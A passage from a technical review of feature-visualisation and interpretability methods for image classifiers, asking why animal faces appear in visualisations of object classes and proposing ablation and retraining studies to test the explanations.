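VITAL does well partly because its objective resembles the test. An image that matches the features of real photographs in one model should also resemble them in another model's features. The supplement to *VITAL* shows that the reference photographs directly affect the result. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent and the FID rose from 59 to 113, while ResNet-50 still assigned the images to the intended class 99.9 per cent of the time. Content from outside the class can therefore enter a visualisation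 without changing how the network classifies it.

The results for MACO are surprisingly low, because its images are made by maximising ResNet-50's own logit. They are also far below the 82 to 97 per cent that Fel and colleagues report for other classifiers. The two groups used different versions of the ResNet and different image sizes. MACO also raises the logit on small crops, so the network may respond differently to the whole image.

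The low scores are still relevant to stray faces, because they mean that another class's logit usually rose higher than the target's. For example, ResNet-50 labelled one MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. If many of the top-scoring classes on images made for object classes were animals, that would be good evidence that the images contain animal features. The paper does not list the top-scoring classes by type, but anyone with the images could count them.

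VITAL can also weight each activation by its relevance to the class score. When Görgün and colleagues did this for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, only the cap and the colour of its spores remained in the image. Weighted images are a better guide to what the network uses, but the researchers found them harder for people to interpret. A face that disappears under this weighting probably came from the photographs and had little effect on the score.

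For hidden units, the recipe can determine whether a viewer sees an animal. The supplement describes a ResNet-50 channel that responds both to burritos and to the bodies of dogs. MACO produces a single image for the channel, while VITAL, using separate groups of reference photographs, produces one image of burritos and one of dog bodies.

### Changing the pictures without changing the classifier

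Geirhos and colleagues asked how far a visualisation can depart from what a network does with photographs. They first built networks in which the two are unrelated.

Their first method adds a small "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit F gives the score for "feather" and unit D responds to doughnuts. They trained a separate classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualisation run. This is easy to learn, because such images look unlike photographs at every stage of the run. Then they combined the three:

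A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For an optimised image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues used a copy of the circuit for every class to replace each class's visualisation with that of the class 100 places along the list. They could also make units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, falling from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent for the top label and from 88.9 to 88.3 per cent for the top five. The same method could make the visualisation for "hammer" show a Labrador while the network still recognised hammers as before.

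The second method needs no separate classifier, because optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. In a ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to each unit in one layer:

new output = y + ReLU(w · x + b)

Here y is the old output, x is the input to the layer, and w is a new set of weights. Setting b to a large negative value kept the extra term at zero for every photograph, so that it became active only at the levels that optimisation reaches. All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly identical visualisations, and the accuracy did not change.

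Nobody has suggested that ordinary classifiers contain such circuits. But the gap that the second method exploits exists in ordinary networks too, and the umbrella example above depends on it. Training uses only photographs, so it does not correct how the network behaves at activations that photographs never produce. The gap is smaller in robust networks, where a few photographs activated some units slightly more than the visualisations did. If stray faces depend on this gap, they should be rarer in robust networks.

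### Path similarity in ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualisation of a class shows how the network recognises that class, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of the class do. They call this path similarity.

To compare two pictures, they rank all the activations in a layer for each picture and correlate the two rankings. The result, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They then place the visualisations on a scale between two baselines:

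s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs within a class, and r_diff compares photographs from different classes. The score is 1 if the visualisation resembles the photographs as much as the photographs resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs from a different class do.

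The comparison used ten randomly chosen classes, ten visualisations per class, and 138 layers and sub-layers. The similarity score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

To check whether any unusual picture would do badly on this test, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains only things that have no ImageNet class. Through most of the network, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing were still more alike than a visualisation and a photograph of its class, so ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the result.

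The middle layers, where many detectors for animal parts are found, respond differently to visualisations and photographs. This fits the idea that a face could be prominent in a visualisation but unimportant in photographs. However, the test does not identify the units responsible for the difference, and odd colours and repeated fragments of a hammer would also lower the score. By ImageNet's usual numbering, six of the ten classes were animals, and the published averages combine them with the objects.

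The scale also exaggerates small differences where the two baselines are close. If r_same is 0.42 and r_diff is 0.40, a change of 0.01 in r_vis moves the score by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap was below 0.01, but gaps as narrow as this one could remain. The low scores in the early layers are therefore less striking than they appear, though scores near 0 through so much of the network are hard to dismiss.

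### What a highest-scoring image can tell us in theory

A better optimiser would not remove the problem entirely. Geirhos and colleagues prove a result about an ideal visualisation, which finds the exact images that give a unit its highest and lowest activation and reports both values. Let f(x) be the unit's activation for an image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They ask how well someone could predict f(x) for a new image from those images and values alone.

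Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every function there is another with the same two extreme images and the same two values on which that rule is wrong by at least half the range.

The proof uses simple functions defined along a gradual blend from the lowest-scoring image to the highest-scoring one. One function stays at its minimum until the halfway point and then climbs to its maximum. Another climbs to its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. Their visualisations are identical, but the first function gives the halfway image the minimum score and the second gives it the maximum.

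The result depends on what one already knows about the function. It holds if one knows only that f is a neural network, even one trained in the standard way to minimise its average error. It also holds if one knows that f is made of straight pieces or always increases with its input. Exact prediction is possible if f is known to be constant or a straight line with a single input, but neither resembles an image classifier. If one knows a low enough limit on how fast f can change, one can at least tell whether a new picture lies nearer the maximum or the minimum.

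This worst-case result shows that misleading functions exist, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The result also assumes that the visualisation is the only evidence, whereas someone studying stray faces has the network and can feed it any picture. So the theorem rules out using a class visualisation alone to determine how a face affects the network's response to photographs.

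### A reply from Leap Laboratories

Geirhos and colleagues first released their paper in 2023, and two researchers at Leap Laboratories replied in *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023), a paper about their own method. Tagade and Rumbelow argue that low path similarity is a fault of particular recipes. They respond to the theorem by saying that test sets have the same weakness, since two networks can agree on every test picture and differ on the next one.

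Their program adjusts the pixels directly. It first makes an image for which all the classes are about equally likely, which should stop the starting noise from favouring one of them. It then raises the target logit for 512 steps, penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly rotating, rescaling and shifting the image. The hidden units are not necessarily equally active in the starting image, so face channels could still begin with an advantage.

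They tested 11 randomly chosen classes, eight of which are objects by ImageNet's usual numbering. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and measured how closely different pictures matched that average. The table gives the correlations averaged over all layers.

| Pictures compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tagade and Rumbelow's images | 0.54 | 0.56 |
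| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Their images matched the average better than real photographs of the class did. The older Fourier recipe did much worse than the new method on the three classes for which they show both. In ResNet-18, it scored 0.31 against 0.54 for "flute", 0.33 against 0.61 for "mosquito net" and 0.22 against 0.53 for "Alaskan malamute". The network and classes were the same, so the recipe alone had a large effect on which units the images activated. This is the strongest support here for the view that a class visualisation reflects its recipe as much as its network.

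The path similarity result is weaker evidence that the new images are faithful. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of random alterations and kept the one with the highest path similarity, so they selected the recipe using the same measure they report. They selected it on a single class, goldfish, which was not among the 11 classes. That makes the result more convincing, but the images may still do better on this measure than on others.

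Comparing against an average also favours the optimised images. Each photograph has its own background and pose, which make it differ from the average of 100 photographs. An optimised image without these details could match the average better than any real photograph, even if it lacked something important. Geirhos and colleagues compared pictures with individual photographs, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

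The five best combinations of settings for goldfish also had nearly the same path similarity scores, between 0.560 and 0.564, although the maximum rotation ranged from 30 to 180 degrees. If the amount of rotation affects whether eyes appear, path similarity may not be enough to determine which image to trust. Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be reliable, and Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method does not deal with fooling circuits.

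### The face in the academic gown

Tagade and Rumbelow also used their images to predict how ResNet-18 would treat new photographs. The image for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard", the flat square graduation cap, showed a much weaker face. They predicted that a face would make the network more likely to mistake a mortarboard for a gown, and that the network would recognise gowns better on lighter-skinned people.

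To test the first prediction, they compared photographs of mortarboards with and without a face, making sure that those with faces contained no gowns. ResNet-18 correctly classified 92.3 per cent of the photographs without a face and 70.5 per cent of those with one. The average probability it assigned to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when a face was present.

They don't give the number of photographs. If the percentages are simple proportions, there must have been at least 13 pictures without a face and 44 with one, because no smaller samples round to those figures. At those sizes, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). With about 40 pictures in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.01).

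The two groups also differed in more than the face. A mortarboard in a photograph with a face is usually on somebody's head, so it is tilted, surrounded by hair and shoulders, and takes up less of the frame than a cap photographed alone. The network may have responded to any of these differences, so the experiment shows an effect of photographs that include a face, but the face itself may not be the cause.

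The second result is less convincing. ResNet-18 recognised gowns in 72.5 per cent of the pictures of lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent of those of darker-skinned people. Tagade and Rumbelow say that they collected 50 pictures for each group, but 72.5 per cent of 50 is 36.25 pictures. Both percentages would fit groups of 40. With either group size, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in five. Both predictions also come from a single pair of related classes, and we don't know how often such predictions would succeed for others.

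Even so, the gown is the best example of a face in a class visualisation that probably reflects how the network treats photographs. The program did not copy the face from reference photographs, as VITAL might have done, and the image led to a correct prediction. Co-occurrence explains this easily, since people wearing gowns usually have their faces showing. The recipe may have affected how clearly the face appeared, but an artefact of the recipe would probably not predict the network's mistakes. Tagade and Rumbelow do not report whether the older recipe also produces a face for "academic gown", which would be useful to know.

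None of this applies to animal faces. Dogs rarely appear in graduation photographs, and no comparable experiment has taken a snout in the visualisation for a hammer or a castle and then tested photographs with and without a dog. The recipe has a large effect on path similarity, so some stray animal faces would plausibly disappear under Tagade and Rumbelow's method. But that alone would not show that the old recipe created them. The network could contain face units that add to many logits only when their activations go far beyond the normal range, and a recipe that keeps activations close to those of photographs would hide such units.

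## Testing whether a class depends on face units

Suppose a run for "hammer" leaves a snout in one corner of the image. The image shows that a picture containing a snout can get a high hammer logit. To check whether the snout helps, a researcher can cover it with a neutral texture and compute the logit again, then do the same for patches of equal size elsewhere in the image. If covering the snout lowers the logit from 30 to 27, the snout was adding about 3.

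That still leaves most of the conjecture untested. The snout may not be necessary, because another run might reach 30 with handles and steel heads alone. The units that respond to the snout may be scattered through the network and lack the connections that would make them a subnetwork. A snout that adds 3 is hardly dominant if the rest of the image adds 27, or if snouts add nothing to the other 601 non-animal classes. We can't settle these points by looking at a finished image, because they depend on what would happen if the image or the network were different.

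### What people can predict from optimised images

A photograph that activates a unit may contain a dog's eyes, ears and fur together, whereas an image optimised for the unit is supposed to contain only what activates it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can use optimised images to identify what causes a unit to activate.

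Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate one channel of InceptionV1. Beside them were two copies of a photograph that also activates the channel strongly, each with a square patch over a different part. The researchers had placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If the nine images show a dog's eye, for example, the sensible choice is the copy with the eye still visible.

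Different groups of 50 online participants saw different kinds of reference image, and two of the researchers also did the task with every kind. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| A mixture of the two | 67 | 68 |
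| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

Optimised images raised the success rate by 7 percentage points compared with no references, but were no better than ordinary photographs. Most of the success did not come from the optimised images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden is correct 63 per cent of the time and requires no knowledge of the channel. In an earlier laboratory study, the same group asked which of two different photographs activates a unit more, and for that task photographs were more helpful references than optimised images.

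People who saw the optimised images also disagreed more with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.33 for people who saw photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar. The disagreement is another reason to have several viewers count the faces in class visualisations.

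The experiment tested hidden channels rather than class logits, and a patch of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters. Some channels were also much easier than others. Still, people learned so little about what drives a channel from nine images of it that one person's reading of a single image for "hammer" is weak evidence about what drives the hammer logit. The low path similarity that Geirhos and colleagues later found may be one reason the images helped so little.

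### Switching off the face units

A researcher with access to the network doesn't have to rely on people's predictions. Ablation means setting the activations of chosen units to zero, leaving the rest of the network alone, and running the same pictures through it again. For a group of face units F, a picture x and a class c, the effect is

Δ(F, c, x) = z_c(x) − z_c(x, with F switched off)

If F contains only final channels, Δ equals the sum of weights times activations that defines dominance by weight. If F includes earlier units, Δ also measures their indirect effects through later units.

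A face unit can add almost nothing to the logit on photographs but a great deal on the class visualisation, as in the umbrella example. A study of stray faces therefore needs ablation on photographs, to test whether the class depends on face units in ordinary use, and on the class visualisation, to test whether they raised the logit there.

The test needs to record logits as well as accuracy. Suppose a face adds 4 to all 1,000 logits. Switching off the face units would then lower every logit by 4, which would leave the order of the classes, and so the accuracy, unchanged. Yet an optimiser maximising the hammer logit could still raise it by drawing a face. Training makes such a uniform effect unlikely in the final layer, where each channel's weights average roughly zero across classes, but a test that records only accuracy could easily miss a weaker version.

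Zero can also be an unnatural value for a unit. If a unit's activation is about 2 on nearly every photograph, later layers have adapted to that level, and setting it to zero may disrupt them in ways unrelated to faces. One remedy is to set the unit to its average over photographs without faces. Another is activation patching, which replaces the unit's activation with its value on a second picture, such as the same hammer image with the snout painted out.

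Finally, units can substitute for one another. Some pooling steps in InceptionV1 pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values. If neighbouring positions in an eye channel have activations of 5.0 and 4.8, switching off the first lowers the pooled value by only 0.2, but switching off both lowers it by 5. Ablating face units one at a time could therefore miss most of their effect.

### What happens to object classes without face units

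Two neuroscience studies bear on whether face units form a working system. The first, *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022), found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed separate systems for the two, though nobody had built in the separation. The networks also separated other categories to varying degrees.

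However, the training of those networks favoured specialisation unusually strongly. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, a later study that draws on the same training sets, describes a network whose final layer covers 1,714 people and 423 object categories, so 80 per cent of its possible outputs are particular people. An ImageNet-1k classifier has no such classes. A face system that is separate from the object system also does not fit the conjecture, which requires face units to raise the logits of objects.

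The closest published test is in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, where Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) switched off face units and measured the effect on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used an AlexNet trained on the ImageNet photographs without labels. It was trained to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, while keeping the numbers in its output as independent of one another as possible.

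To find the face units, the researchers showed the network greyscale pictures made for brain-scanning experiments. There were 288 each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as a face unit if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other kind of picture, after a correction for the number of tests. They identified units for bodies, scenes and words in the same way. The network did not produce class scores, so they trained a final layer to do so. On average, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 61.5 per cent of photographs.

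Prince and colleagues then set all the face units in every layer to zero. The classes that lost the most accuracy included several dog breeds, along with "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. Top-five accuracy on the ten most affected classes fell by 53.2 percentage points. The researchers chose those classes with one set of photographs and measured the loss with another, so the figure isn't inflated by picking classes that had done badly by chance. When they switched off the scene units instead, accuracy on the same ten classes rose by 2.4 points.

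This is strong evidence that object classes can depend on face units in ordinary photographs, and it suggests that the dependence is selective. Across the 1,000 classes, those whose photographs activated the face units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy (correlation −0.61), so activation accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the losses. If face units were essential to nearly every class, we would expect a loss even in classes whose photographs hardly activate them.

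The results for seat belts and cradles fit co-occurrence well, since the network seems to have learned that people often appear with those objects. The faces in the test pictures were human, yet the units that preferred them also mattered for telling dogs apart, which supports the earlier suggestion that human and animal faces share units.

Prince and colleagues repeated the experiment with random units, matching the number of face units in each layer. The losses no longer varied meaningfully between classes, and their correlation with activation fell close to zero. This rules out the number of missing units as the explanation, but not their strength, because a random unit may be much less active than a face unit. The units for scenes, bodies and words are a better comparison on that point, and switching them off damaged other classes. For example, scene units mattered for certain places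 and large objects, and word units for insects, padlocks and wallets.

They also tested the connections between face units in different layers. When they switched off the face units in only the first five layers, the next layer's response to faces fell sharply compared with its response to other pictures. So the face units in different layers work together, much as the word "subnetwork" implies. But the same happened with the units for bodies, scenes and words. On this evidence, the network has at least four such subnetworks, and these results don't show that the one for faces is dominant.

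Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary classifiers. First, a penalty pushed most of the final layer's weights close to zero, which limits how many classes any unit can affect directly, although the results also held without the penalty. Second, an ordinary classifier learns its earlier layers from class labels, which include many breeds of dog. Prince and colleagues did find face units in an AlexNet trained with labels, but their main lesion experiments used a network whose earlier layers were trained without them.

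Their results also concern photographs, so they say nothing directly about the faces that an optimiser might add to an object's image.

### Tracing a logit back to its units

Ablating many groups for many pictures takes a long time. Attribution methods estimate the contribution of every unit at once. The simplest multiplies each activation by the gradient of the logit:

A_k = a_k × ∂z/∂a_k

For the final channels of ResNet-18, activation times gradient equals w_k h_k, the channel's exact contribution to the logit. For earlier units, it only approximates the effect of ablation. Suppose a face unit has an activation of 5 and feeds a later unit that subtracts 3 and outputs any positive remainder. If the later unit has a weight of 1 for "hammer", the gradient is 1 and the face unit's estimated contribution is 5, but switching it off lowers the logit by only 2. Attribution is therefore useful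 for finding candidate units, which the researcher should then ablate.

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) use attribution to find what supports a class. They take about 500 photographs that the network assigns to the class and record the activations in a late layer. They score each position with an attribution method called DeepLift and discard the positions that lower the class logit. They reduce the remaining activations to four recurring patterns and illustrate each with the most similar crop from the training photographs.

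To check the result, they stack the four crops into one picture and run the network on it, using only crops that the network does not assign to the class individually. A ResNet-50 gave the stacked picture the intended label for 911 of the 1,000 classes. In the "basketball" example, the network labelled the separate crops as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball, another volleyball and a horizontal bar, but gave the stack a probability of 0.96 for "basketball". Two of the crops together, showing a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, produced a probability of 0.87.

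So parts of people can make a classifier report a ball, as co-occurrence again predicts. The same method could show whether any object class has a face among its four patterns, and the stacking test would show whether adding the face crop changes the classification. This would not show that the class needs the face, because four other crops could work just as well. The method also starts from photographs, so it would miss a face unit that becomes influential only at activations reached by an optimiser.

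Herdt and Otero Baguer also compare classes directly, because similar classes tend to get similar explanations. Their four patterns for "Alaskan malamute" produced a picture that the network labelled a Siberian husky, with a probability of 0.42 against 0.26 for the malamute. They then trained a simple linear classifier to separate the activations that support one breed from those that support the other, and used its scores in place of attribution. The network labelled the new picture a malamute, with a probability of 0.81.

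Contrasting classes in this way removes whatever they have in common. It would suit the academic gown and the mortarboard, where the question is whether a face favours one over the other. It would be a poor test of dominance by reach, because if faces add 3 to the logits of both "hammer" and "screwdriver", comparing the two classes would hide the effect the conjecture predicts.

### Finding the circuit for a class

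Ablation and attribution both need a list of units to examine. Circuit discovery tries to produce the list automatically by searching for a small part of the network that is enough to produce a given behaviour. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues extracted subnetworks of this kind from vision models and changed the models' predictions by editing them. If searches for the "hammer" circuit kept returning face units, that would support the conjecture.

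Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build several circuits for a single picture. They start from units that respond to it unusually strongly, within the top 1 per cent of each unit's responses to all the pictures. They switch off one of these units and measure the fall in every unit of the next layer:

s = max(0, f(a) − f(â))

Here f gives the activation of the later unit, a is the list of activations in the earlier layer, and â is the same list with one unit set to zero. A large fall from f(a) to f(â) suggests that the two units are connected. The method repeats this test from each connected unit until it finds no more connections. For one photograph of a scoreboard, a ResNet-50 yielded 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

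A researcher could feed in a hammer visualisation instead of the photograph and see whether the snout has its own circuit. However, Kwon and colleagues keep a connection only if the two units also share many of their most activating photographs. This filter makes the circuits easier to interpret, but it would discard a link from an eye detector to a channel for shiny metal, which is the kind of link the shared-units explanation depends on. The test would therefore work better without the filter. The circuits also reveal little about how much the snout adds to the logit, so ablation would still be needed.

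The circuit found for a class can also change with the photographs used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit for "African crocodile" that contained units for birds as well as teeth. A face unit could enter the hammer circuit in the same way if a few of the hammer photographs showed a carpenter's face.

Their remedy is to run the search many times, each time deleting a random share of the photographs. A unit enters the final circuit only if more than a fraction τ of the runs select it. They prove that, with high confidence, the decision then stays the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of photographs, where

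r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

and p is the probability of deleting each photograph. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, for instance, r is 5. On photographs that differ from the training set, the resulting circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41 per cent fewer units.

This would help to remove accidental face units, but a stable unit may still be there because faces often appear alongside the object. If nearly every photograph of a trombone shows the player's face, a face unit will stay in the trombone circuit however many photographs Anani and colleagues' method deletes. The guarantee covers only changes to the set of photographs, so a unit can meet it without having anything to do with trombones.

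*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extends the search for class circuits to vision transformers, which process images as patches. It uses activation patching with pairs of pictures, one intact and one altered to remove the evidence for the object while still looking natural. Pairs of hammer visualisations with and without the snout would suit this method well. It would be hard to remove the snout without leaving a conspicuous blank, which could itself change many activations.

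### A study that could decide

The four explanations predict different results, but no single measurement can distinguish all four. A convincing study would first count faces, then switch off face units, and then retrain the network.

To count the classes that produce faces, a researcher could make 15,000 images, using three recipes and five starting images for each of the 1,000 classes. At least one recipe should maximise the probability instead of the logit. Three viewers who don't know the classes would mark each image for faces, using a written rule, such as two eyes or an eye with a snout. At five seconds an image, the three viewers would need about 63 hours in total. If 5 per cent of the 602 non-animal classes produced faces under one recipe, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a handful of classes from hundreds.

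The count also needs a baseline. One could shuffle each object class's final-layer weights among the channels and optimise images for the resulting meaningless score. If these images contain faces as often as images optimised for the real classes, the faces have little to do with what the network has learned about hammers or castles. They might come from the visualisation method, or from face channels that are easy to activate whatever score is optimised.

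Next, the researcher would choose face units by a strict criterion, separately for human and animal faces, and confirm them on a second set of pictures. This should remove many units that pass by accident, since Prince and colleagues found that the category preferences of units in an untrained AlexNet did not carry over to new pictures. The comparison groups should match the face units in number, layer and typical activation. It would also help to include a group of units that respond to something else specific, such as wheels or text.

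The study would switch off each group in turn and measure the logits and accuracy on object photographs that contain no people or animals, and the logits on the original class visualisations. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the accuracy for one class can easily be off by several percentage points. Averages over many classes and changes in the logits would be more reliable.

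The researcher would then make the class visualisations again with the face units off and compare the highest logit each run reaches with the earlier result. If the hammer run reached 30 before and reaches 29.5 without face units, the face was optional. If it now reaches only 18, while turning off the wheel units instead barely lowers the logit, the class visualisation depended heavily on the face units. The disappearance of the faces would not prove the conjecture, because any explanation predicts it: in a network without face detectors, drawing a face does little to raise the logit.

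Retraining without animals is harder to do fairly, because removing the 398 animal classes also leaves a smaller and less varied training set, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A fairer design would compare a network trained on the 602 remaining object classes with one trained on all 398 animal classes and 204 of the object classes, so that both have 602 classes. Comparing the two networks on images from the 204 object classes they share would then show what the animals contributed. Several networks of each kind would be necessary, because the random starting weights may determine which features share a unit.

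A further version would keep the animal classes but remove every photograph that shows an animal beside an object. The network would still develop snout detectors, but it could no longer learn that a dog is evidence for a ball. If dogs then disappeared from the ball's visualisation, they had probably appeared there because the original training photographs showed dogs and balls together.

### What each explanation predicts

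The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main cause of the faces. "Training pictures" here means co-occurrence, because capacity explains the faces only in combination with another cause.

| Test | Dominant subnetwork | Training pictures | Shared units | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count faces over all classes | Hundreds of object classes | Classes whose photographs contain faces | Scattered classes, often with few animals in their photographs | Number changes greatly with the recipe |
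| Switch off face units, original visualisations | Logits fall in hundreds of classes, more than for other groups | Logits fall where photographs contain faces | Logits fall in classes that use the shared units | Little change if the faces are leftovers |
| Switch off face units, photographs without faces | Little change | Little change | Accuracy or logits fall in classes that use the shared units | Little change |
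| Repeat the visualisations with face units off | Highest logit falls in hundreds of classes | Highest logit falls where photographs contain faces | Some object parts disappear as well | Nearly the same logit; some eye-like patterns may remain |
| Retrain without any animals | Animal faces disappear; human ones may remain | Animal faces disappear | Other unrelated things appear in their place | Snouts disappear; round, eye-like patterns may remain |
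| Remove animals only from photographs of objects | Little change | Animal faces disappear from the affected classes | Little change | Little change |

Retraining without any animals is the least useful test for choosing between the four explanations, though it is among the most compute-intensive. All four predict that detailed snouts will disappear, because nothing in the training data would lead the network to learn them. The test can show that the animal classes are necessary for the faces, but this wouldn't rule out a dominant subnetwork, which might itself result from training on those classes. Removing animals only from the object photographs is more useful, because only the co-occurrence explanation predicts a large change.

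Photographs without faces are the best test of whether units are shared between faces and other features, because the units of a separate face subnetwork should be almost inactive on them. Some cases would still be mixed, since a face subnetwork can include shared units.

It is harder to tell whether the faces come from the recipe or from a subnetwork that influences the logit only at extreme activations, since changing the recipe could remove the faces in both cases. Switching off the face units and measuring the logit of the original images again can help. If the old recipe drew a face that added nothing, the logit will barely change. If the face units were driving the run, it will fall. If it falls but a new run recovers it without faces, the recipe determined which of several equally good images appeared.

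The prediction for the dominant subnetwork needs a threshold, or almost any result could count in its favour. One reasonable threshold is that, in at least half of the non-animal classes, switching off face units lowers the logits of class visualisations more than switching off any matched group of units does. A result limited to seat belts, cradles and academic gowns would then count against the conjecture, even if the effect there were large.

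Researchers have already run parts of this study. Prince and colleagues' lesion experiments are closest to the ablation test on photographs, although their photographs included people and animals. Xu, Zhao, Baek and their colleagues trained networks without various kinds of face, but they examined face units and responses to test pictures rather than what appears in class visualisations. The comparisons of recipes did not count faces, although Tagade and Rumbelow checked one face from a visualisation against photographs in their gown test.

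An ablation on the class visualisations themselves would connect these studies, but none of them includes one. For ResNet-18, it would need no retraining and very little computation. The final layer has only 512 channels, so a researcher could generate an image for "hammer", list each channel's contribution to the logit, and see how much of the total comes from channels that respond most strongly to faces.
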